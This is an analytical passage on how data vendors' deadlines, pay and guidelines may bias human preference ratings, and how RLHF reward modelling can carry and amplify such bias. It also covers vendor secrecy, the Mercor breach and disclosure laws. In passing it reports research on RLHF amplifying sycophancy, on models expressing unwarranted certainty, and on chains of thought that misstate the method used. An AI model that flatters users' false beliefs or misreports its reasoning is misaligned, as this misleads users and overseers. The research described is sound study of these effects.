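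Tight deadlines may favor familiar reasoning, since a hurried rater might reject an unfamiliar step she doesn't have time to study. But she might also approve it unread. Her choice probably depends on what her reviewers punish. Rejecting is safer if they look for errors she let through, but approving is safer if they question every rejection and rarely question an approval.

Time pressure could push a model towards longer reasoning, because a long solution can look more thorough to a rater who only skims it. A rater on piece rates can finish more short solutions in an hour, but when she compares two solutions she has to deal with both, so picking the shorter one saves her no time.

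Vendors' records might help settle some of this. Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and invited the raters to do the same job on a new project for $16. Comparing the quality of the work before and after the change would show something about the effect of pay, although Mercor also removed the team leaders and help channels at that time. The cuts to the retail expert's time target allow a similar comparison for deadlines, but some raters probably left as the target fell, and those who could meet the three-and-a-half-hour target may have judged differently from those who couldn't.

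An experiment would give a clearer answer. A vendor could show the same 40 solutions to 200 raters, allow half of them 20 minutes per solution and the other half 50, and pay everyone the same hourly wage. The set would include valid solutions with unusual methods and faulty ones that look routine, each in a confident and a hesitant version. If hurry only makes raters careless, those with 20 minutes should make more mistakes of every kind. If hurry makes them favor familiar reasoning, their additional mistakes should mostly be rejecting valid but unusual solutions and approving faulty routine ones. The vendor could then repeat the experiment paying $25 per accepted task to find out whether the pay scheme adds to the effect.

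## Do vendors' effects on ratings survive into the trained model?

A laboratory combines many thousands of labels, fits a reward model to them, and then limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. If hurried raters do share a small preference for familiar reasoning, the mathematics of these steps suggests that the preference can survive and even grow. Experiments on trained models partly support this, but no known experiment has traced the effect of a vendor's rule or deadline through to a model's choice between two valid methods.

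### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores. If two solutions have rewards a and b, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse. The labels show how often raters chose the first solution, and the reward model learns the gap that would explain this:

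a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters compare two equally good methods on many counting problems, and subtraction is the more familiar method. Unhurried raters split evenly, hurried raters choose subtraction 70% of the time, and hurried raters produce 60% of the labels. Subtraction then wins 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62% of the comparisons. The reward model should learn to score subtraction higher by ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49, although neither method deserves a higher reward.

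Like a project manager's ruling, a shared deadline pushes raters in the same direction, so collecting more labels doesn't cancel its effect. If raters chose at random, subtraction's share would typically fall within about 5 points of 50% after 100 labels, and within about half a point after 10,000. With a shared deadline, a larger sample only makes the laboratory more certain of the 62%.

Testing the reward model would probably not reveal the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that a test can't expose a bias shared by the raters whose judgments it uses. Laboratories hold back some comparisons and check how often the reward model predicts the raters' choices. Here, a reward model that always prefers subtraction would be right 62% of the time and one with no preference only 50%, so the biased one would look better.

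Comparing raters has a similar limit. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on reducing the influence of raters' systematic biases, notes that preference data can show how those biases differ between raters, but not any offset common to them all. A laboratory that knew which labels were hurried could see that the two groups differ by 20 points, but it would still have to decide which group to trust.

### From a reward gap to a habit

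The laboratory next trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. In theory, the best balance of reward and penalty multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-reward solution over the other by e^(gap / λ), where gap is the difference in their rewards and λ is the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.1, this factor is e^4.9, so a model that used both methods equally often before training would then choose subtraction about 134 times as often as last digits.

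| Penalty weight | Odds of subtraction to last digits | Share of solutions using subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 134 to 1 | 99% |

With a weight of 1, the model matches the raters' overall split. With a weight of 0.1, it becomes far more one-sided than the hurried raters, who chose last digits 30% of the time. At that weight, even a much smaller bias would show up in the trained model. If only 5% of the labels were hurried, subtraction would win 51% of the comparisons, and the model would use it about 60% of the time.

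These figures assume that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, that the two solutions earn different rewards only because of their method, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training falls short of this. A reward model must fit many kinds of comparisons at once, so it may learn the preference only roughly, and a lab may stop training early. Other rewards can also cancel the gap. For example, if raters dislike long solutions and subtraction takes more lines, a subtraction solution may lose as much reward for length as it gains for familiarity.

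Later stages of training could also weaken the habit, for instance if they use different raters. Training on verifiable rewards would push the model back towards last digits only if subtraction led to more wrong answers.

### When a majority preference is not enough

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the same mechanism for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that training of this kind makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior tends to go with high reward among the starting model's own responses. If training is gentle, the effect depends on whether responses with the behavior earn a higher average reward than those without it. The highest-scoring responses matter much more when training is strong.

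Winning most comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will spread. Suppose 90% of subtraction solutions beat last digits 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so garbled that they win only 1% of the time. Subtraction still wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower because the garbled solutions lose so badly. Very gentle training would therefore make subtraction slightly rarer. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, training would nearly eliminate the garbled solutions and leave subtraction about 50 times as common as last digits.

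Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and reduced it on the others.

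This is good evidence that rewards affect a model's behavior. It is weaker evidence about how raters affect the rewards, because the researchers did not compare reward models trained on different people's choices. They conjecture that sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Vendors could test this, and whoever designs a project decides whether to split the two jobs.

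They also derive a correction, which lowers the reward for the unwanted behavior just enough to stop training from increasing it. In the counting example, a lab would lower the reward for every subtraction solution by 0.49, and the model would keep using both methods equally. But the lab would first have to know that hurry had inflated the reward for subtraction, and it would need a reliable way to recognize subtraction solutions.

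### Raters under strain

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this reasoning to working conditions. They define a rater's state as her mood, attention and self-control while she works. A "rater state shift" is a systematic, sustained change in that state, shaped by working conditions. The shift becomes a "rater state confound" when her label reflects her state instead of a stable judgment of quality. Confounds that are correlated across raters, for instance because the raters share a vendor's schedule, are called "correlated rater state bias".

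The hurried raters fit these definitions if the deadline changes how they pay attention, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on emotional strain. They propose that raters who see distressing material for long periods come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate her feelings unconditionally, and put off practical advice. The strain could come from the prompts they are rating or from earlier work, such as labeling violent content for the same vendor.

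They derive five predictions:

- A rater's preference for unconditional validation grows the longer she is exposed to such content.
- The trained model shows the comforting style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation for each piece of advice when users are in distress.
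- On prompts where a model could either refuse or offer support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support.

Testing the prediction about exposure requires vendors' private records. To measure the style in models, the audit plan uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, and software measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that offer advice. The researchers use these measurements only if they agree with independent human labels.

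The planned pilot would test whether the measurements detect differences between three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. It can't show how strain on human raters affects a model, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the comparisons newly generated for Tulu 3.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no findings about any deployed model. Most of its evidence on strain comes from content moderation, and a company might also make its model comforting on purpose. A vendor could adapt one of the plan's checks to reasoning by keeping the mix of problems the same and using timestamps to see whether raters choose subtraction more often late in a session or just after a deadline changes. If they didn't, the hypothesis would look weaker for that project.

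### Vendors, hedges and overused words

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open model, makes the most direct public statement about vendors. It reports that different annotation platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". Meta therefore noticed a difference between vendors after training, but the paper names no vendor and gives no figures. The remark also concerns answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, not ratings. One vendor may have hired better writers or given them clearer guidelines.

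In the same paper, Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of raters' choices when they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they called it negligibly better or were unsure. This low accuracy doesn't show that the model learned almost nothing from the close pairs, because even a reward model that had fully learned the hurried raters' bias could score no higher than 62% on the counting comparisons.

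The evidence is more detailed on how models express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. Versions trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions did the opposite. It also examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model and found expressions of doubt in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones.

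The reward model showed a much larger difference, giving plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03 and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, far more often than the data show. Part of the exaggeration may come from the test, because Zhou and colleagues scored the openings alone, while the reward model had learned from full texts. One of the four datasets was also synthetic, and answers that express doubt may have been worse in other ways. Even so, the bias appears in the data, the reward model and the trained models. A model with this bias might drop a useful "I'm not sure this step holds" from a proof.

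*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines whether human feedback leads models to overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before feedback training and one from after, continued about 10,000 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. But Meta also made other changes between the two versions, so this comparison alone can't show that feedback caused the increase.

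The researchers therefore imitated the rating job. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one version of which used more of the words that the later model favored. Participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, where laboratories often recruit raters, chose one abstract from each pair they saw. After the researchers removed careless participants, the versions with more of these words were chosen in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. By the earlier formula, a bias of this size and a penalty weight of 0.1 would turn even odds into about 2.6 to 1.

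The result for "nuanced" doesn't fit this explanation well. Its use rose more than any other word's, but when the wordier version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have started to notice the word and dislike it. If Meta's raters had felt the same way, their feedback should have made "nuanced" rarer.

The cause of the overall preference also matters for judging vendors. If the words were more natural to the participants because of their age or dialect, the vendor's recruiting would affect the model. If participants who skimmed took impressive words as a sign of quality, a longer deadline might reduce the effect. Juzek and Ward did not test these explanations against each other.

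### Preferences that need no vendor

Raters may favor familiar solutions even without a deadline. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to prefer responses to which the starting model already assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More preference data does not remove this bias. Grading models may also favor text they can easily predict, according to studies summarized in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), so a laboratory can't count on removing the bias by replacing its raters with a grading model.

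This complicates the counting example, which assumed that unhurried raters split evenly. If unhurried raters chose subtraction 58% of the time, and hurry raised the overall figure to 62%, the vendor's deadline would account for only 4 of the 12 points above an even split. Someone who saw only that a model overuses subtraction could not tell how much of the overuse came from the vendor.

Formatting raises the same problem. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters and GPT-4 both prefer longer answers, bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. A solution formatted as a numbered list may therefore win regardless of its method. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that standard training magnifies subtle patterns like these. It corrects for them by adding pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. A laboratory could do the same for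 subtraction, but it would first have to decide how often subtraction should win.

### Models trained on different people's ratings

Researchers can test whether the choice of raters matters by training copies of the same model on ratings from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, where 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. They trained seven models of different sizes on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants.

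The groups' preferences carried over to the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The differences are small, and a language model assigned the scores, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Compared with an untrained copy, keeping every rating reduced toxicity scores by 0.242, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous cases by 0.039. The gap between the first two is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. The amount of data may partly explain these results, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers and a unanimity rule discards all of them. Whatever the cause, a vendor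 that delivers only the winning label could similarly limit the reduction in toxicity in its customer's model.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared human ratings with ratings by a GPT model as training data for models that had to imitate the values of people in different countries. It used the same two training methods with both kinds of ratings. Human ratings preserved the models' accuracy more consistently, but neither kind reliably made the models equally accurate for all countries.

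These experiments come closest to testing whether a vendor's choice of raters matters, but they examined values and tone, not how the models reasoned. They compared different groups of people, or human raters with non-human ones. The researchers did not give similar raters different guidelines or deadlines.

### The missing experiment

No published study is known to have trained the same model on the same tasks while varying only a vendor's guidelines, deadlines or audits, and then measured which method the model uses. The experiment would need a few hundred problems that each have two sound methods, and pairs of correct solutions matched for length, format and confidence. A vendor would assign raters at random to four groups and pay them all the same hourly wage:

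| Group | Guidelines | Time per pair | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Choose the clearer solution | 50 minutes | Accepts either method |
| Guidelines | Also favor methods that generalize | 50 minutes | Accepts either method |
| Deadline | Choose the clearer solution | 20 minutes | Accepts either method |
| Audit | Choose the clearer solution | 50 minutes | Accepts only the familiar method |

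The baseline group would show how much raters favor familiar solutions without any pressure. The researchers would then train several copies of one model on each group's labels, because two training runs can differ even with the same data. They would give every copy new problems and count how often it used each method in its correct answers. They would also check the chain of thought where they could see it, since a model can present a method it didn't use.

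If the deadline group chose subtraction more often than the baseline group but the two sets of models behaved alike, the effect would have been lost in training. If the models also differed, the researchers could train them further on problems with checkable answers and see whether the difference lasted. Repeating the experiment with several penalty weights would test whether the habit grows as the formula predicts.

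Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. *BA-DPO* reports that each of its runs, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, needed only one graphics processor. Raters would cost more. At 2,000 judgments per group, raters who used all the time allowed would work about 5,700 hours in total, which would cost roughly $280,000 at $50 an hour. A large vendor or laboratory could afford that, and could save money by using easier problems with shorter time limits. A result from a small open model might not hold for a frontier model, which goes through many more stages of training, so a laboratory would have to repeat the experiment on its own model.

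## Can outsiders check what vendors reward?

A vendor or a laboratory could run that experiment and keep the result private. Outside researchers would first have to find out what the vendor told its raters and which laboratory trained on the answers, and they rarely know either.

### What keeps guidelines private

Vendors typically make raters sign confidentiality agreements, so a rater who publishes her guidelines risks losing her work and being sued. Code names also hide the client. On Outlier, circe's friend worked on projects called Green Eggs and Ham, Cabbage Patch and Green Wizard, and he couldn't list the work on his résumé. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor's raters don't know whose AI they are training. If one of them leaked a rule about good reasoning steps, readers would learn what the project rewarded but not which model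 the project trained.

Laboratories have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Competitors who saw a laboratory's rubrics on petroleum engineering would learn what it plans to release next. The rubrics may also have taken months of trial and error to write. Even circe, who wants laboratories to disclose more about where their data comes from, concedes that data sources are crucial company property.

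Laboratories and vendors can also argue that people would game published rubrics. A competitor could train a model on the exact criteria of a test, and a rater who knew the gold answers could pass without reading the tasks.

These arguments are strong for gold keys and test questions but much weaker for general instructions. Raters already know the sentence about methods that generalize, and the model in training already earns reward for following it, so publishing it wouldn't help either one cheat. Google has published its guidelines for search raters since 2015, even though website owners have an obvious reason to exploit them.

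Secrecy can also make the ratings worse. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, recommends always telling raters how the data will be used in its *Good Instructions Checklist for Data Enrichment Projects*. A rater might prefer last digits if she knows her choices will train a tutor for ten-year-olds, but subtraction if she knows they will train a model that helps mathematicians. If she knows only that the project is called Green Wizard, she has to guess how her choices will be used.

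### Owners, buyers and rivals

Laboratories also keep their methods secret from one another, so they care who owns a vendor. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly cut ties with the company (TechCrunch, *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*). The stake carries no votes, but Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and other senior staff (Field, *Scale AI still exists and it's suing an ex-employee over corporate espionage*). People who move from a vendor to a laboratory may remember how the vendor's other customers define a good answer. There is no public evidence that Meta learned anything this way, but Scale's other customers could hardly have verified that it hadn't.

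Vendors depend on a small group of buyers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A vendor this dependent on its clients has little reason to tell outsiders that a client's rule rewards bad reasoning. The dependence also supports the view that laboratories decide what gets rewarded, because a client that brings in so much money can usually get the guidelines it wants if it cares enough to ask.

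Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to startups and large businesses outside AI. Many of those customers will probably know less than OpenAI about writing guidelines, and may leave more of that work to Mercor.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, also sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data. In December 2026, the founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor for its Chinese business, according to a Forbes story relayed in Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody replied that Chinese clients bring in less than 1% of Mercor's revenue, and denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. His critics had a commercial motive, but secrecy also makes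 it hard for him to clear his name, because he would have to show somebody the rubrics to prove that two customers received different ones.

Scale AI and Mercor have a different conflict of interest because they sell training data and also publish tests of the models trained on it. Suppose the same bankers write Mercor's training rubrics and the criteria for its test of professional work, and they all prefer answers that state the growth assumption on a separate line. A model trained on those rubrics would learn to do this and score higher on the test without valuing companies any better. Mercor could then cite the higher score as evidence that its data works.

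Nobody has shown that this happened. Mercor keeps most of its test private, which stops laboratories from training on the tasks but also stops outsiders from comparing them with the training data Mercor sells. Outside specialists could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. A laboratory that suspects a vendor's test makes the vendor's data look better than it is can at least try its model on tasks that somebody else wrote.

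### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

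Clients worried about their training methods as well as the contractors' personal details. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on Wired's reporting, says the breach may have exposed how several laboratories select and label data and train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and 茄子 reports that the suspension was still in force in July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

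Much of this remains unconfirmed. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* lists as firm only that the attack reached Mercor, that Mercor contained it, and that at least one major client paused work. Nolan also describes the exposure of clients' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed.

Mercor's clients Meta and OpenAI evidently thought that it might hold material worth stealing, since they would have had less to investigate if it only recruited people to work in a laboratory's own system. That material could include guidelines the laboratories had written as well as rules Mercor had added, so the breach doesn't help decide between the first two views. But it does show that several competitors had entrusted parts of their methods to one company, while the people who use their models couldn't see those methods.

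PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports at least seven proposed class actions following the breach. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor "strongly" disputes the claims in these suits. If the monitoring claim is true, some laboratories already have records that could show which ratings were hurried, and they could compare those ratings with the rest.

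### Three laws on disclosure and working conditions

None of the three laws most likely to open up this trade requires anyone to publish rater guidelines. The table describes them as adopted.

| Law | What a company must disclose | Who receives it | Does it reach guidelines? | Does it reach raters' conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template under the AI Act | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The public | No | No |
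| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of training datasets, including the types of labels | The public | Only the names of the labels | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | How automated systems monitor workers and make decisions about them | Workers, their representatives and, on request, authorities | Only indirectly | Yes |

The European Commission published its template for public summaries of training content in July 2025, largely so that copyright holders could find out whether developers had used their work. Developers therefore mainly have to report where content came from. Ratings bought from a vendor may count as training content, but a developer could describe labels for a million reasoning steps in one sentence without saying what made a step good. The AI Act also requires developers to document their training methods and how they obtained their data, and to give this documentation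 to the EU's AI Office on request. A regulator could therefore learn more than the public, though this requirement doesn't mention rater guidelines either.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, comes slightly closer to letting outsiders check what vendors reward. It requires developers to list the sources or owners of their datasets, which might lead some to name a vendor. For labeled data, they must also describe the types of labels. OpenAI could meet that requirement for PRM800K by writing "positive, negative and neutral". Readers would not learn from this that the project's paper defines those words in two ways, or how long raters had to choose between them.

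The Platform Work Directive would matter more to raters. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so what a rater can demand depends on whether her country has done so. The directive covers platforms that organize work done in the EU and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. These platforms must give written reasons for closing an account, let the worker ask for a human review, and give workers a way to talk to one another privately. circe's friend had none of this on Outlier, but he was studying in the United Kingdom, where the directive doesn't apply.

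The directive could also reveal a little about what vendors reward. If a vendor's software removes raters who disagree too often with gold tasks, the vendor has to tell them the main factors behind such decisions. A rater would then know that she can lose her job for disagreeing, but not whether the gold key accepts last digits.

### Lawsuits over employment status

In the United States, raters have sued, arguing that they are employees. Workers brought such claims against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, and Futurism, citing New York Magazine, counts three class actions against Mercor in the seven months before its report on the breach. In July 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reported a similar suit over thousands of college students and others whom a company had recruited to train models. The suit alleges that the company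 controlled their assignments, pay and work methods. No court is known to have ruled on whether raters at Scale, Surge or Mercor are employees.

Guidelines could become evidence in these cases. Miller Shah's *Construction Worker Misclassification Leads To $1.7 Million D.C. Settlement* (2026) explains that, under the federal test, having little control over how the work is done is one sign that a worker is an employee. A rater's lawyer could show the court a long document telling the rater how to judge each kind of answer. The vendor could reply that contractors routinely follow specifications, such as a customer's choice of paint color, without becoming employees.

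In court, it helps a vendor to say that its raters use their own judgment, but to sell their ratings to a laboratory that wants Coyne's extension model, it has to promise that they will judge as the laboratory would. A vendor that sells expert opinion as evidence can say much the same thing to courts and laboratories, unless its audits remove the experts who disagree.

Even so, the suits may reveal little about which reasoning vendors reward. California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the work falls outside its usual business. A company that sells ratings would struggle to prove that about rating, so a judge might never need to read the rating guidelines. If lawyers do obtain the guidelines, a protective order can keep them from the public.

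Many such cases also end before a ruling. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) discusses a proposed $272.5 million settlement between the ride-hailing company Lyft and California officials and other plaintiffs. Lyft would not admit that its drivers were employees, and the question would remain undecided. Raters could win a similar sum without their guidelines becoming public. The complaints are public, but they describe pay, monitoring and deadlines, so outsiders will probably learn more from these cases about working conditions than about rubrics.

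### Publishing the instructions

Laboratories and vendors could disclose what they reward without a court order. The only significant drawback to publishing a project's instructions is losing any advantage they give over competitors, and a laboratory could reduce that loss by waiting until it has released the model.

As an outsider, Coyne could criticize the instructions for InstructGPT raters only because OpenAI released them in 2022. OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own values or the community's standards. If raters read it differently, the data mixes answers to several questions, a fault he calls fragmentation. He suggests that such wording may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

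Outsiders who read only the instructions would not see the project manager's ruling on "clearer", because she sent it in a message after the project began. Laboratories would have to publish such rulings too, with dates and the name of the company that made each one. Open research projects such as HelpSteer3 have published their guidelines, but no large vendor is known to have published a log of its rulings.

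### A record attached to each dataset

A short record for each dataset could list the vendor, how it paid raters, how long they had for each task and how it settled disagreements. If raters for one dataset earned $25 per accepted task and had 20 minutes for each, while raters for another earned an hourly wage with no target, a researcher would know to start with the first dataset when checking for hurried judgments. She would still have to look at the labels to find out what the raters preferred.

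Vendors already track time and pay, so the risk in disclosing them is mainly commercial. Competitors would learn who supplies whom, and customers would learn how little of the price reaches raters on some projects. circe proposes a more modest record that gives at least the geographical or demographic origins of the data, and praises Google DeepMind for crediting the data and evaluation experts behind its model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's PRM800K paper similarly thanks Scale AI, but neither acknowledgment includes information about deadlines.

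### Two vendors, one sample

A laboratory could send the same 1,000 pairs of solutions to two vendors with the same instructions and compare how often raters prefer the subtraction solution. If raters at both vendors had the same preferences, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points. If raters preferred subtraction 62% of the time at one vendor and 50% at the other, the gap would almost certainly be due to something about the vendors, such as their recruiting, rulings, audits or deadlines.

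The raters would cost $12,500 per vendor at 15 minutes a pair and $50 an hour. That is small compared with the cost of a 200,000-comparison project, and a university group could afford to buy the labels itself if the vendors would take the order. A vendor that recognized the test might assign its best raters to it, so the buyer should mix the pairs into ordinary work or not say what they are for.

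The comparison can't reveal a preference that both vendors share, and it doesn't show which vendor is right. Raters also move between platforms, so two vendors may be paying some of the same people. Clients have used this method before. The company with the gas station footage sent several vendors the same job, and Meta noticed differences between vendors while building Llama 2, but neither company published its comparison.

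### Independent audits

An auditor with access to both the laboratory and the vendor could trace a preference to its source. She might find that the laboratory asked for the "clearer" solution, that the vendor's project manager defined "clearer" on the third day, and that from the fourth day labelers far more often chose solutions that used subtraction. None of the other remedies could connect the laboratory's request, the manager's definition and the labels. She could publish the finding without printing the rubrics or naming the product.

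An outside audit would need specialists who can tell an unfamiliar argument from a bad one, probably for weeks. It would also give one more organization access to the guidelines, which is a real risk after the breach at Mercor. If the vendor chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would also have a reason to please the vendor.

AI laboratories have begun to admit outsiders for other purposes. In *AI #197*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. It isn't clear whether they will see what vendors tell raters. There is no known independent audit of a vendor's guidelines and rulings.

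### Splitting the question

Coyne's proposal to split ratings into separate questions would give each question its own raters, instructions and way of handling disagreement. Applied to the counting problem, it might look like this:

| Question | Who answers it | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is every step valid? | Mathematicians chosen for their ability to find errors | Check who is right, then record one answer |
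| Which solution do users find easier to follow? | A representative sample of users | Record the percentages |
| Should the model favor methods that generalize? | The laboratory, or a representative group whose decision it agrees to accept | Adopt a written rule |

The laboratory sees only that subtraction won when it gets a single verdict. If it got separate verdicts, it could also see that both solutions are valid, that users find last digits easier, and that subtraction won because of the rule about generalizing. The project manager could no longer settle that question by defining "clearer", and an outsider could ask who wrote the rule.

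The proposal would require more rating and more computing. Coyne accepts that the burden of too many separate procedures would eventually outweigh their benefits, and notes that this kind of training already takes a growing share of laboratories' computing power. He cites some earlier work that separates qualities in a limited way, and research in which ratings of individual aspects worked better than overall ratings. Neither tests the full proposal, with different people and procedures for each question.

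Somebody also has to combine the answers into one reward. Suppose subtraction scores 0.6 for ease and 1 for generality, while last digits score 0.9 and 0. If those two scores make up the whole reward, subtraction wins unless ease counts for more than about 77% of it. Whoever sets that weight decides which method wins, and that could be the vendor. Coyne replies that a single overall verdict also contains weights, but unwritten ones. He would treat the choice of weights as one more question to assign to the laboratory, to people with relevant knowledge, or to a group with the standing to decide.
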